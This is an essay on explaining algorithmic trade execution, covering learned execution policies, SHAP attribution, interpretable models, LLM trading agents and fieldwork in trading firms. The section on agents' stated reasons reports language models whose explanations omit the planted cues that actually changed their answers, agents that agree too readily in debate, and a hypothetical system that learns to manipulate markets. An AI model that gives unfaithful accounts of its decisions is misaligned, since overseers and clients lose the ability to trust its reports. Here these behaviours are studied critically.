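Replay can prove that the algorithm paid 50.06 because it was more than 2,000 shares behind, but it cannot show why the limit should be 2,000 rather than 3,000, or that clients are better off with it. To justify the limit, the broker needs the tests it ran when it chose the number and results from thousands of orders since, which are noisy. It would also have to judge the rule by what anyone could have known at 11:14. Azencott and colleagues point out that the best trading rate depends on market conditions over the whole life of the order, and some of those conditions were still in the future. If a developer picked 2,000 five years ago because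 it was a round number, the broker can replay the trade perfectly and still be unable to tell the client why it was a good idea.

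## Experiments with learned execution algorithms and methods for explaining them

A developer who set a threshold of 2,000 shares because it was a round number can at least tell a client so, but an algorithm that learned from simulated trading may contain no such threshold. Researchers have tried to explain learned algorithms by averaging their behaviour, translating them into simpler rules, or estimating how much each input contributed to a decision. Trading agents built on language models also give reasons in words. It is often unclear whether these explanations match what the program computed.

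### How an algorithm learns to execute

In *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders*, Cheridito and Weiss (2025) trained an algorithm to sell 20 or 60 lots (units of an asset) within 150 seconds. It acts every 15 seconds, so it makes ten decisions per order. Buying works the same way in reverse.

Before each decision, the algorithm receives a list of numbers called the state. The list covers the best prices, the volume waiting at five price levels on each side, recent orders and cancellations, the latest price change, the time, and the lots left to sell. It also includes the price and queue position of each of the algorithm's own waiting orders. For a 60-lot order, the state contains more than 140 numbers.

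The action divides the remaining lots into seven parts. The algorithm sells one part immediately, offers five parts at successively higher prices, and holds back the last part.

The reward scores what happens next. If the algorithm sells $m_n$ lots in step $n$ and receives $c_n$ for them, then

$$r_n = \frac{c_n - m_n p_0}{M}$$

where $p_0$ is the best bid at the start and $M$ is the size of the whole order. Selling 6 of 60 lots at 999 when the starting bid was 1,000 gives a reward of $-6/60$, or $-0.1$. Over all ten steps, the rewards add up to the average price received minus the starting bid, which is a version of implementation shortfall with the sign reversed.

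The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action. Here it is a neural network, a program that repeatedly multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes them through a fixed curve. During training, the program picks actions at random around the network's output, so that it tries different things. It then compares the rewards that followed each action with what a second network, $V$, estimates is usual from that state:

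$$A_n = \sum_{k=n}^{9} r_k - V(s_n)$$

In the simplest version of the method, the weights $\theta$ then change by a small multiple $\eta$ of an average over many simulated orders:

$$\Delta\theta = \eta \;\overline{A_n \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_n \mid s_n)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_n \mid s_n)$ measures how likely the policy is to choose action $a_n$ in state $s_n$. If the result was better than usual, $A_n$ is positive and the change makes that action more likely in similar states, while a worse result makes it less likely. Each change averages over 1,280 simulated orders, and training took about one and a half to two hours. After training, Cheridito and Weiss switch off the randomness, so the same state always produces the same action.

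The reward is the only part of the code where a person specified what good trading is. The rest multiplies and adds, and the same lines run whether the algorithm sells everything or waits. Each weight is the result of thousands of small changes, each averaged over many orders, and no record connects its value to a reason such as "we were behind schedule". The reward is also a limited justification because it measures average revenue but not risk, as Cheridito and Weiss point out. A client who dislikes uncertainty could therefore object to an action that is fully justified by the reward.

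### What averages over thousands of orders reveal

Cheridito and Weiss tested the algorithm in three simulated markets. In the first, other traders act at random. The second adds tactical traders, who react when buying and selling interest in the order book are out of balance. The third adds a strategic trader with a large order of its own, which is a buy order in half the runs and a sell order in the other half.

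They also retrained the algorithm without some of its inputs, a method called ablation. The table gives the average result over 10,000 simulated orders, in ticks (the smallest price step) per lot relative to the starting bid. "Equal slices" is the simple schedule, which offers a tenth of the order at each step.

| Market and order | Equal slices | Learned, all inputs | Without book volumes | Without order flow and price change | Without own orders' positions |
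|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 20 lots | −0.06 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Random, 60 lots | −1.40 | −0.72 | −0.73 | −0.79 | −0.77 |
| With tactical, 20 lots | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| With tactical, 60 lots | −0.96 | −0.25 | −0.36 | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| With strategic, 20 lots | −0.36 | 1.13 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| With strategic, 60 lots | −1.45 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

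The learned algorithm beats equal slices in every setting, and removing the order-book volumes hurts performance most in four of the six. A firm could use these results to choose which data to buy, but they do not show what the original algorithm relied on. Each ablation trains a different algorithm, which may learn to get the missing information from other inputs. In the first row, removing order flow and price change does not affect the average, but the original algorithm may still respond to both. The version trained without the positions of its own orders also appears to receive, through another input, how much of the order is waiting at each price.

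The differences are also small compared with the variation between individual orders. In the last row, removing the algorithm's own positions worsens the average result by 0.13 ticks, while individual results have a standard deviation of about 2 ticks. If results are roughly normally distributed, the complete version would beat the reduced one in about 52 per cent of comparisons between two independent orders.

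To study the algorithm's behaviour directly, Cheridito and Weiss plot how many lots remain unsold at each moment, averaged over 10,000 simulations. The curves show that, with 60 lots to sell, the algorithm sells more slowly when tactical traders are present. That makes sense, because a large visible offer prompts those traders to sell too. In the third market, the number of unsold lots varies much more between simulations, since the algorithm sells faster or slower depending on what the strategic trader does.

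The average can then describe an order that never occurs. Suppose that, halfway through, the algorithm has 10 lots left whenever the strategic trader is selling and 50 whenever it is buying. The average curve passes through 30, although no run does. The average first action in this market has a similar problem because it combines large immediate sales with large amounts held back. Cheridito and Weiss explain that selling at once is better when the strategic trader is selling, and waiting is better when it is buying. This is plausible, and they could test it by separating the two kinds of run. But they can describe the behaviour this way because they built the market and know which trader is which, whereas a broker explaining a real order doesn't know what kind of trader was on the other side.

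### Splitting the policy into levels or translating it into a formula

Bacoyannis, Glukhov and colleagues (2018) described work at JPMorgan, which was already running its second learned system for placing limit orders, in *Idiosyncrasies and challenges of data driven learning in electronic trading*. They wanted to replace traditional algorithms that had grown to tens of thousands of lines of code as developers added special cases. They wrote that in some regions the operator must be able to explain how an algorithm's actions produce the best possible result for the client.

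Part of Bacoyannis and colleagues' answer was to split the algorithm into levels. Some policies learn narrow tasks, such as how to place a patient order or an aggressive one, and each has its own short-term reward. A higher-level policy learns how to combine them over a longer period. The split was partly practical, because an algorithm that acts every second makes 3,600 decisions an hour, compared with about 200 moves in a game of Go. But they also argue that separate responsibilities make it easier to understand what the algorithm does and why.

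The split probably helps to locate a decision. If the upper level called for an aggressive order at 11:14 and the lower level chose the price of 50.06, an investigator knows which level to examine for each choice. But each level can still be a neural network, and the paper reports no test of whether anyone understood the divided algorithm better. Bacoyannis and colleagues also acknowledge that a trade that looks bad now may look excellent by the end of the day, which makes it hard to judge one level's choice alone. One of their open questions is how to let learned agents tackle harder problems without losing the ability to explain them.

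Translation is more ambitious. Leal, Lauriere and Lehalle (2020), in *Learning a Functional Control for High-Frequency Finance*, trained a network to set the trading speed for every five minutes of the day, then compared it with a standard formula that banks and regulators already know. They trained it first on simulated prices and then on two years of data for 19 shares in Toronto. (Their method differs from the trial and error described above, but it also leaves the policy in a set of weights.)

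In the standard formula, the trading speed at any given time of day is a straight-line function of the quantity left to trade. Leal and colleagues therefore take each of the day's 77 time steps, collect the speeds that the network chose for different remaining quantities, and fit a line:

$$\nu_t = \beta_1(t) + \beta_2(t)\,q_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $\nu_t$ is the speed, $q_t$ is the remaining quantity and $\varepsilon_t$ is the difference between the speed and the line's estimate of it. At 11:15, the line might give a purchase of 100 shares plus 2 per cent of the remaining quantity, which is 1,480 shares when 69,000 are left. The fit, $R^2$, is the proportion of the variation in speed that the line accounts for.

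When the cost of an unfinished order rises with the square of its size, as in the Almgren–Chriss model, the line's fit is almost 100 per cent. Leal and colleagues then used a power of 3/2, which they consider more realistic. With one choice of risk settings, the fit stayed close to 100 per cent. With another, it began the day at 40 per cent, fell to zero, and rose to 80 per cent by the end, so the line would not help explain to a client a trade made in the middle of that day.

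The paper's conclusion that the learned policy "almost belongs" to the familiar family therefore seems too strong for that setting. However, $R^2$ can exaggerate the gap. If the network trades at nearly the same speed whatever quantity remains, there is little variation to explain, so $R^2$ can be near zero even though a flat line would predict the speed well. A firm would learn more from the size of the error. Leal and colleagues report a largest relative error of 4 per cent with squared costs and 35 per cent with the other kind.

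Even a perfect fit gives only the rule the algorithm follows, not the reason for it. The value of $\beta_1$ rises and falls over the day, and Leal and colleagues write that this "most probably" reflects daily patterns in volume and in the spread. They had to infer this even though they had the network, the data and the fitted line. The basic network has two inputs and three layers of five units, which works out at about 80 adjustable numbers. These would all fit on a page, but reading them would not explain why the algorithm traded faster at 11:15.

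### Feature attribution and an example where it misleads

The best-known method of feature attribution is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. It applies the Shapley value to a model's inputs, as in the earlier example of the schedule and the router, by averaging what each input adds over every order in which the inputs can be added. For a group of inputs $S$, $v(S)$ is the model's output when those inputs take their actual values and the others take reference values, which are often averages over past data.

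Suppose a model gives the action "pay the asking price" a score of 0.9 at 11:14, compared with an average of 0.3. SHAP might assign 0.40 of the 0.6 difference to being behind schedule, 0.15 to a narrow spread and 0.05 to buying pressure. This breakdown may not predict what would happen if one of the inputs changed, even though it looks like a causal explanation.

Take two simple rules. Rule A trades one unit only if the spread is narrow and buying pressure is high. Rule B trades half a unit for each of those conditions. At 11:14 both conditions hold, so both rules trade one unit. With a reference state in which neither condition holds, the outputs are:

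| Conditions that hold | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow spread only | 0 | 0.5 |
| High buying pressure only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under rule A, whichever condition comes first adds 0 and the second adds 1, so each averages 0.5 over the two orders. Under rule B, each condition adds 0.5 in either order. SHAP therefore gives each condition 0.5 under both rules. But if the spread had been wide, rule A would not have traded, while rule B would have traded half a unit. A client can't tell from the attributions whether the trade depended on the spread.

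Using a different reference changes the numbers but doesn't solve the problem. If each condition holds half the time, independently of the other, and the reference is the average over those cases, each condition gets 0.375 under rule A and 0.25 under rule B. Neither value shows what would happen if the spread widened.

One remedy is to measure interactions as well. For two inputs, the interaction is the output when both conditions hold, minus the output when each holds alone, plus the output when neither holds. This is 1 for rule A and 0 for rule B, so it distinguishes them. But 140 inputs form almost 10,000 pairs, not counting groups of three or more, and nobody could use a list that long as an explanation.

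Inputs from an order book also tend to move together. *An 'Inverse' Experimental Framework to Estimate Market Efficiency* (2026) summarises the book by price levels that are almost copies of one another, so SHAP may divide the credit among them arbitrarily. The study totals the attributions separately for the buying and selling sides, which hides any arbitrary division within each side. It also warns that its plots of how predictions respond to an input describe the fitted model, not causal effects.

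The usefulness of an explanation also depends on which output it explains. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that researchers mainly use SHAP on classifiers, and that for a trained agent the input becomes the state and the output becomes the action. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) separates an agent's behaviour, the outcomes it achieves and its predictions of those outcomes, and argues that earlier explanations had conceptual faults. This separation is useful for execution. For example, *KANFormer for Predicting Fill Probabilities via Survival Analysis in Limit Order Books* (2025) uses SHAP to show which inputs affect the predicted chance that a limit order will trade. If the predicted chance was 30 per cent at 11:14, the attributions help to explain that figure, but not whether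 the algorithm should then have paid 50.06, which depends on a different part of the program.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

The replay described earlier works for a learned policy as well as for written code. With the stored weights and the state at 11:14, a firm can try every shortfall from zero to 5,000 shares and may find that the action changes at 1,740. This is a faithful causal explanation of one decision, but that threshold holds only while the other 140 or so numbers in the state stay the same. A minute later, the action might change at 2,600 shares, or not at all. With written code, the firm could give the client one rule that covered both minutes.

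Replay can also test a proposed explanation. If an attribution ranks the spread first, changing the spread should affect the action more than a comparable change to a lower-ranked input. If the explanation is a simplified copy of the policy, the copy should choose the same actions as the original, especially in states similar to the one being explained.

Recent studies of trading models come close to testing whether an explanation is faithful to the model. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) describes an agent trained to trade on order-book data and a linear policy, derived from the agent, that a specialist can read. According to the paper, the linear policy captures most of the information and still makes a profit. But profit is a weak test of faithfulness, because two policies can earn similar amounts while trading at different times.

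*Explainable Deep Learning for Price-Trade Dynamics* (2026) uses a different check. It extracts patterns from a model of how prices and trades affect each other. In one pattern, the model predicts that trading will continue in the same direction if the previous trade left the price unchanged, but that this tendency will weaken or reverse if the price moved. The study compares the model's predictions with averages computed directly from the data. Agreement suggests that the model learned something real about the market, but does not establish that a particular explanation describes the model's computation, because a pattern can be true of the market and still have little effect on a given prediction.

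### The case for models that need no explanation

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks much of this effort is misplaced. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that an explanation simpler than its model must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that always agreed with the model could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the model nine times out of ten, the user cannot tell whether they agree in a given case. Rudin also denies that a model generally has to be opaque to be accurate. She writes that when the inputs are well organised and meaningful, models that people can understand often perform about as well, although they take more work to build.

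Her main examples come from fields such as criminal justice, but her argument applies fairly well to the linear trading policy. If the linear version is close enough to the original to explain it, and is also profitable, a broker could trade with the linear version instead. The results of Leal and colleagues with squared costs also support her argument, since their network did not quite match the standard formula and a broker using it would lose readability without gaining anything.

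An obvious reply to Rudin is that readability sometimes costs money. Leal and colleagues found that the network did better than the formula under the more realistic cost. Cheridito and Weiss's algorithm also beat two simple hand-written ones, but this is weaker evidence against Rudin because neither of them adjusts its orders to the state of the order book. The result shows that using the book helps, but a short written rule that also used it might have done as well as the network.

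It is also unclear what makes a model interpretable. Zachary Lipton argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that the word covers several different properties, and that a linear model with many heavily processed inputs may be no easier to understand than a neural network. Few clients would be satisfied with a linear execution rule with 140 weights as an explanation. Readable models may not help people catch errors either. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021) that people who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its large mistakes.

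Rudin's position looks strong for setting a schedule, where a formula with a few terms already handles most of the task. It is harder to judge for choosing the price and size of each child order without a fair comparison of a network and a good readable rule that have the same inputs. Her argument also allows for using imperfect explanations to find faults. If an attribution suggests that an algorithm is responding to the rebate, a developer has good reason to rerun the decision without the rebate.

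### Trading agents that give their reasons in words

A trading agent built on a language model can write a paragraph about every decision, which seems to make its trades easier to explain. However, most of the agents in these experiments choose what to hold, not how to execute an order. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveys 185 studies published up to 30 September 2026, including 80 that test complete trading systems. It contrasts these agents with conventional models, which give predictions without explicit reasoning, and adds that explanations will match execution only if the agent works from well-defined market data and the system keeps structured logs of its decisions. Many studies don't meet these conditions. The survey found that only 47 of the 80 report how a decision becomes a trade, and the same number report explicit trading costs.

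The clearest recent test of language models' stated reasons is *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026). Wang had models play Texas Hold'em and checked separately whether each action matched the decision the model wrote down and whether that decision followed from the model's written reasoning.

The action nearly always matched the stated decision, with mismatches in 0.7 per cent of decisions for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4 per cent for DeepSeek-Reasoner. For these figures, Wang's software read the decision from a fixed label. When it instead extracted the decision from free text, mismatches appeared to rise to between 22 and 26 per cent in the two models where this was possible, largely because the software misread sentences that mentioned several options. A firm that checks its agents' written reasons automatically could easily make the same mistake.

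To test the second step, Wang asked the models to write down their estimated chance of winning, the price of staying in as a share of the pot, the rule and their decision. The rule was to fold if the chance was below the price, to raise if it was more than five percentage points above it, and otherwise to call, which means matching the current bet. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated a 42 per cent chance against a price of 16.7 per cent, restated the rule correctly, and called when it should have raised. The model made 218 such errors in 1,928 decisions, and all but one were too cautious. In a further test, telling the model to apply the rule mechanically cut the error rate from 13.9 to 6.8 per cent.

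Such errors made up a third of the mistakes that Wang could classify for Haiku, but only 8 per cent for DeepSeek-Reasoner. A trading log could have the same fault. An agent might record that it is 2,100 shares behind and that its rule is to buy when it is more than 2,000 behind, but then wait. Each line would look reasonable to a hurried reader, although the stated rule could not have produced the decision.

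The poker test compares the model's words with each other and with its action. It can catch a bad explanation, but an explanation that passes may still be wrong, because a model could write a rule that fits its action when something else in the prompt determined that action. Wang cites a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues that tested for this by planting misleading cues in prompts. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention them. A broker could run a similar test by adding a line about Exchange B's rebate to the prompt. If the agent then switches to Exchange B and explains the switch only by the number of shares on offer there, its stated reason is incomplete.

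Some trading experiments examine the text of agents' explanations more than its influence on their trades. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) used a second language model to label whether each explanation mentioned the agent's current holdings, past prices or news. These labels show what the agents wrote about, which may differ from what affected their choices. In the same study, delaying the agents' trades made results worse, so their choices did depend on current information. Neither result connects a particular piece of news to a particular trade.

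Other studies find faults in the reasons themselves. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) reports that the models did many tasks correctly, but also finds inconsistent data, misread financial figures and arithmetic mistakes behind plausible text. In *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026), a model strongly favoured pairs of shares that tend to move together, and gave a separate reason for each share. Even if both reasons are sound, an investor who reads them separately would miss that the model had in effect made the same bet twice.

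Better-looking reasoning does not guarantee better trading. *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (2026) had several agents debate a portfolio and record the discussion. Even when the study's measure of reasoning quality was at its maximum, long, unconstrained debates could lower returns because the agents began agreeing with one another too readily, so a compliance officer who read only the transcript might well prefer the worse portfolio.

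### Whether explanations change what people do

In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), Ben David, Resheff and Tron tested how explanations affect people's willingness to follow an algorithm. They recruited 449 people online to run an imaginary lemonade stand for small sums of real money. Each day, participants saw a weather forecast and decided how many cups to make. From the third day, an adviser suggested a number, and they could switch to it.

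The advice worked the same way for everyone, and only its description differed. One group heard that a human expert had produced the number, and another heard, without further explanation, that an algorithm had. Three more groups saw an explanation of the algorithm. The general explanation mentioned years of data from lemonade stands. The feature-based one added the participant's own sales and market demand, and the performance-based one instead added that the advice was 90 per cent certain.

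On the first day of advice, 73 per cent of the performance-based group followed it, compared with an average of 57 per cent for the other algorithm groups. The advice was then perfect until day seven, when the adviser recommended that everyone make ten cups and nobody wanted any. The next day, the number of people following the advice fell by 41 per cent in the group without an explanation, but by 16 per cent in the feature-based group and 21 per cent in the performance-based group. At the end, participants who had seen an explanation offered an average of 1.77 game coins (worth two US cents each) to keep the adviser, compared with 1.01 for those who had seen none.

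None of the explanations described how the advice was generated. While the adviser was perfect, Ben David and colleagues set its advice equal to the upcoming demand, which no analysis of past sales could have revealed. The feature-based explanation was therefore false, but it still made people more forgiving of the mistake. Forgiving it was reasonable in this game because the advice became accurate again, but the explanation gave participants no way of knowing that it would.

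The evidence is modest because several of the differences are only just statistically significant and the study made many comparisons. A professional trader with years of cost data would probably pay less attention to one sentence than somebody playing for a few dollars would.

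## Fieldwork inside trading firms

Professional traders are harder to study than online volunteers because trading firms guard their code and rarely let outsiders watch them work. Most of the fieldwork on trading models that their own users cannot explain comes from one research group, based at Copenhagen Business School and funded by the European Research Council. *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine-learning-driven finance* (Hansen and Borch, 2021) draws on 182 of the group's interviews, held between late 2017 and late 2020 with people at hedge funds, banks, brokers, exchanges, regulators and firms that trade with their own money. It focuses on 45 people who had applied machine learning to investing, trading or managing risk.

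Firms adopt learned models to reduce what Hansen and Borch call natural uncertainty, the ordinary uncertainty about what prices and other traders will do. But using these models introduces critical model uncertainty, the inability to explain how and why a model arrived at its predictions and decisions.

### Forecasts and orders

This research is mostly about forecasts rather than execution. Suppose a neural network predicts that the share trading at 50.06 will rise within a minute, and the firm buys 400 on Exchange B. The firm does not understand its forecast if nobody can say which patterns in the data produced the prediction. To understand the execution, the firm would need to know why the order was for 400 shares and why it went to Exchange B.

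Either problem can occur without the other. A firm may use a short written rule to turn an opaque forecast into orders, such as buying at the asking price whenever the predicted gain exceeds the spread. A portfolio manager may have an excellent reason for buying a stock but send the order to a broker's algorithm she knows almost nothing about.

The people Hansen and Borch quote mainly build forecasting models or manage risk, and none describes carrying out a client's order. The firm the group observed most closely, Tyler Capital, has no clients. *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) describes it as a London company with about 50 staff that trades futures with its own money, mostly at high frequency on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. Since 2014 it has relied entirely on strategies its machine-learning system produces.

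The distinction between forecasting and execution matters less in high-frequency trading, where a forecast covers such a short time that it largely determines when to trade and at what price. The sociologists' findings about forecasts probably apply fairly well to an algorithm that prices child orders second by second. They apply much less to a router or to a parent order that passes through several firms.

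### From written strategies to learned ones

*Machine learning and social action in markets* (Borch and Min, 2022) divides automated trading into two generations. In the first, people define the trading rules, and in the second, the system develops its own. Borch and Min base this on 213 interviews, 94 of them with people at firms that use machine learning, and on observation of one firm that specialises in it. They argue that the second generation doesn't fit the sociologist Max Weber's idea of social action, which is behaviour that a person directs at others and attaches a meaning to. Sociologists usually explain market events by what the participants meant to do. When the system has devised the strategy, its developers can say what they meant it to achieve, but they didn't intend the individual trades.

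Hand-written strategies could also be hard to explain. ScienceNordic's *Stock markets are facing a major challenge*, a popular account of this research, describes firms whose teams of traders compete with each other. Managers have trouble keeping track of which algorithms their traders are developing and how these interact. Two of a firm's algorithms may trade against each other, which can lose money and can be illegal. A manager at such a firm might be unable to explain a trade that a colleague could easily explain.

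It is unclear how far the second generation has replaced the first. ScienceNordic claims that learned algorithms dominate the financial markets but gives no figure. Min and Borch wrote that most algorithms used by brokers and trading firms still followed instructions that people had defined. Their statement seems safer for the years they studied, but their interviews ended in December 2020, so it may no longer hold. Borch's *Trading Beyond Understanding* (2026) draws on more than a decade of fieldwork, including over 200 interviews according to the University of Copenhagen, where he now works. He calls the learned systems "trading automatons" and says they are becoming more opaque even to their designers.

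### Why many firms choose simpler models

A developer at a large British hedge fund told Hansen and Borch about the best model the team had ever produced, which had done well in ten years of backtests (trial runs on historical data). Senior management refused to trade on it because the developers could not explain where its predictions came from. Hansen and Borch also cite press reports that two large asset managers, Man Group and BlackRock, shelved models for similar reasons.

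The fund never traded on the vetoed model, so nobody found out whether its advantage was real. The veto is therefore not clear evidence against Cynthia Rudin's view that readable models often perform about as well as opaque ones. Twelve of the 45 machine-learning users raised the problem of overfitting, in which a model learns accidental features of its training data as if they were lasting patterns. Financial data make this especially likely because they are very noisy and their patterns change quickly.

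A rough calculation shows how little ten good years may prove. Suppose a rule is worthless, so that its true average profit is zero, and its profit varies from year to year with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Its average over ten years then has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{10}$. If developers try 1,000 such rules, independent of one another, the best will typically come out about 3.24 standard errors above zero:

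$$3.24 \times \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 1.02\,\sigma$$

On paper, this worthless rule earns an average yearly profit as large as its standard deviation, so it appears to lose money in only about one year in six. Developers usually check a model by testing it on data that were not used to train it. This works well the first time, but if they keep reusing the same test data and choosing whichever model does best, they are fitting those data too.

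Management could therefore reasonably have distrusted the backtest. An explanation would have helped if it had given a cause likely to persist, such as funds having to sell at the end of each quarter.

A second reason for preferring simple models is that it is easier to predict how they will behave in unusual markets. An analyst at an American hedge fund told Hansen and Borch that traders and portfolio managers would never put money on a model they did not understand. He thought they were right, and recalled pricing financial products so complicated that it was hard to tell how they would behave under stress. He thought linear regression would always be around because it is intuitive, whereas nobody can keep track of a network with ten or more layers.

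*The Virtue of Simplicity* (Hansen, 2020) draws on interviews with quants, the mathematically trained staff who build trading models, in this case with machine learning. Hansen found that they had made a working rule of preferring simple models. They cite Ockham's razor, the principle that one should not assume more things than necessary, and Hansen reports that they apply it to keep some human control over the model and to be able to interpret it.

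Quants aim for a modest understanding of their models. Hansen writes that they speak of having a "feel" for a model, meaning that they grasp its basic logic and can interpret its output, but can't account for every detail. A quant with a feel for a model might know that it tends to buy after sharp falls and notice when it stops doing so. That helps the quant decide whether to keep using the model, but it is far from enough to explain what caused a single trade.

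Firms also have a commercial reason not to make their models too simple. A former portfolio manager who now sells analytics told Hansen and Borch that a model should be transparent enough to show its basic logic but complex enough that competitors cannot easily copy it.

### What staff do when something looks wrong

The clearing division of a large European bank provides one of the clearest examples in the interviews. The bank settles its clients' derivatives trades and lends them money to trade with, so it loses money if a client's algorithm goes wrong. Its risk team built a neural network that learns each client's usual trading pattern and flags departures from it. Clients made about four million transactions a day on the local exchange alone.

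The head of the team described a client that normally trades once a second, or once every fifteen minutes, but suddenly makes 10,000 transactions in one second. A risk manager would then phone the client and ask whether something was wrong or it had changed its strategy. If the client says it changed strategy on purpose, the bank has an explanation it can use.

The client's answer may be enough to tell the bank whether its loan is in danger. But the bank still doesn't learn why the algorithm made those trades, and it can't easily check the answer because it doesn't know its clients' strategies. The network that flagged the trades is also opaque. Anyone can see what is odd about 10,000 trades in a second, but in a subtler case the risk manager might have to work out what the network had reacted to before knowing what to ask.

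Borch and Min (2022), in *Toward a Sociology of Machine Learning Explainability*, followed one trading firm's attempt to explain the predictions of its deep neural network. They describe the attempt as an interaction between staff and machine. This interaction had anthropomorphic elements, in which people treat a machine as if it were human, and technomorphic ones, in which they treat human qualities as if they were a machine's. They compare the relationship to companionship between species.

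The comparison may be useful, because a shepherd who has worked with a dog for years can often predict what it will do without being able to say why. If the staff know their network in a similar way, they may recognise odd behaviour long before an outsider would. But they would struggle to write this knowledge down for a client, and the firm would lose it when they left. Their familiarity also does not show that they are right about why the network behaves as it does. Checking that would take the kind of test described in the previous section.

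### When a firm switches its system off

Min and Borch had unusually good access to Tyler Capital. They conducted 23 interviews with 18 people there, visited three times over a year and a half for a couple of days each, and read 324 pages of internal documents, including incident reports. One of the incidents shows how the firm decided to stop trading.

In February 2017, a ship dragging its anchor cut both undersea cables that Tyler Capital used to monitor its trading in Chicago. The network supplier had laid the cables far apart so that a single accident would not break both. The trading system was unaffected because it ran on a server next to the exchange's own, but staff in London could no longer monitor its orders closely.

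Staff learned from an automated alert that they had lost the connection. The head of trading took charge under a procedure the firm had written in advance, and worked with its engineers, the network supplier and the exchange. He switched to the exchange's manual monitoring tool, then looked for the cause and assessed the effect on the business. Because the manual tool was slightly slower, he decided it was not good enough and pressed the kill switch, which cancels all of a firm's outstanding orders. By then, almost 30 minutes had passed. The supplier restored the connection about twelve hours later, and the staff then checked the system, reconciled every order and reviewed how they had handled the incident.

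Algorithmic trading firms routinely use a kill switch when losses become excessive. Tyler Capital was stricter than usual because it used one when nothing had gone wrong with the trading. The staff asked whether they could see what the system was doing and whether they could stop it, and they did not need to understand any of the network's forecasts to make the decision.

In the autumn of 2018, the firm hired a US law firm to test it against a worse event, with a simulated disaster followed by a mock court case. In the scenario, several strategies interacted to build up large, aggressive positions and set off a market panic while the usual monitoring was not working. The engineers had to loosen some of the system's controls to make this possible. The firm then had to answer the kind of questions a regulator would ask about its operations and procedures. The lawyers judged the protections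 "extremely strong", and the firm formalised and strengthened some of its monitoring. As Min and Borch report it, the exercise tested how well the firm could account for its controls. A firm could do well in such a test and still be unable to explain why its network had sold at a particular moment.

### Whether tests, limits and monitoring can replace understanding

At an industry conference in London in 2018, Hansen heard a young data scientist present a model for detecting anomalies. Somebody asked why his team had run only a limited number of tests. He replied, "Because it works. And I have deadlines too!"

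The practices that Min and Borch describe suggest that firms can limit losses from automated trades without being able to explain them. The firms they interviewed usually backtest a strategy thoroughly, start with small amounts and increase them gradually. Starting small provides evidence from real trading at a cost the firm can afford. A cap on position size works whatever the cause of an error, and a firm can use a kill switch without knowing what went wrong. People who rely on an explanation, by contrast, may be trusting a false one. Some firms have committed entirely to complex machine-learning models, but Hansen and Borch found that most traders and portfolio managers at other firms remained uncomfortable with models they could not understand.

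Evidence from performance also accumulates faster in some kinds of trading than in others. A firm that places 5,000 orders a day would reach the 9,800 orders of the earlier example in two days, though orders so close together are far from independent. The average client in Beason and Wahal's data would need about 20 years. A high-frequency firm may therefore have good evidence that its own trading works, while a client may have little evidence that a broker's algorithm does.

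Tests can only cover conditions that somebody has recorded or imagined. *Machine Learning, Knowledge Risk, and Principal-agent Problems in Automated Trading* (Borch, 2022) used 213 interviews to compare hand-written and learned systems. It found that some learned systems change the risks that come from missing knowledge, particularly when market conditions shift dramatically. A model's good past performance is least informative at such times, and staff who do not know what the model relies on cannot tell whether the new conditions have removed it.

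Limits have a related weakness, because somebody has to decide what to limit. ScienceNordic accepts that controls are important but argues that the right ones are hard to define when even the developers cannot work out why a system makes its decisions. A cap on position size, for instance, would not stop a system from learning to mislead other traders by placing small orders and then cancelling them. Tyler Capital had separate measures to prevent its system from manipulating the market. A firm can write such measures for forms of manipulation it already knows about, but it may not think of one that the system discovers.

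Human monitoring is slow. Min and Borch report that Tyler Capital, which they considered more committed to reliability than other firms they met, took almost half an hour to stop a system whose response times are often measured in microseconds, though they add that a critical failure would probably have brought a faster response. Stopping can also cause harm. Many firms use stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once losses reach a set level. One firm's sale can push the price down far enough to trigger another's, which can then trigger a third, so firms that each follow a sensible rule can together make the fall worse.

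The practitioners' case is fairly strong in ordinary conditions for a firm that trades with its own money, because the firm bears most of the losses, sees the results quickly and can stop when it likes. The case is weaker for a broker, because the client pays for a badly handled order.

### One research group and a secretive industry

The number of interviews can make this evidence look broader than it is. Min and Borch count 189 interviews at 141 institutions between September 2017 and December 2020, from the same fieldwork that produced the 182 used by Hansen and Borch. The 213 interviews in the two other studies probably include most of the same conversations. The studies are best read as several analyses of one body of material, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie praises Borch's book on the publisher's page, writing that "there is no directly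 competing work", which also means there is little to check the book against.

Tyler Capital let the researchers in and waived its anonymity. Its managers saw the firm as a leader in risk management and hoped to set a standard for the industry, so they had an interest in a favourable account, as Min and Borch acknowledge. The researchers compared what people at different levels said with internal documents and their own observations, and concluded that the commitment to risk management was genuine. They also report that nobody pressed them to flatter the firm, and the firm told them about its incidents in detail. But they could not make these checks at a firm that refused to admit them, and a firm with poor controls has more reason to refuse, so their account of monitoring probably reflects the industry's better practice.

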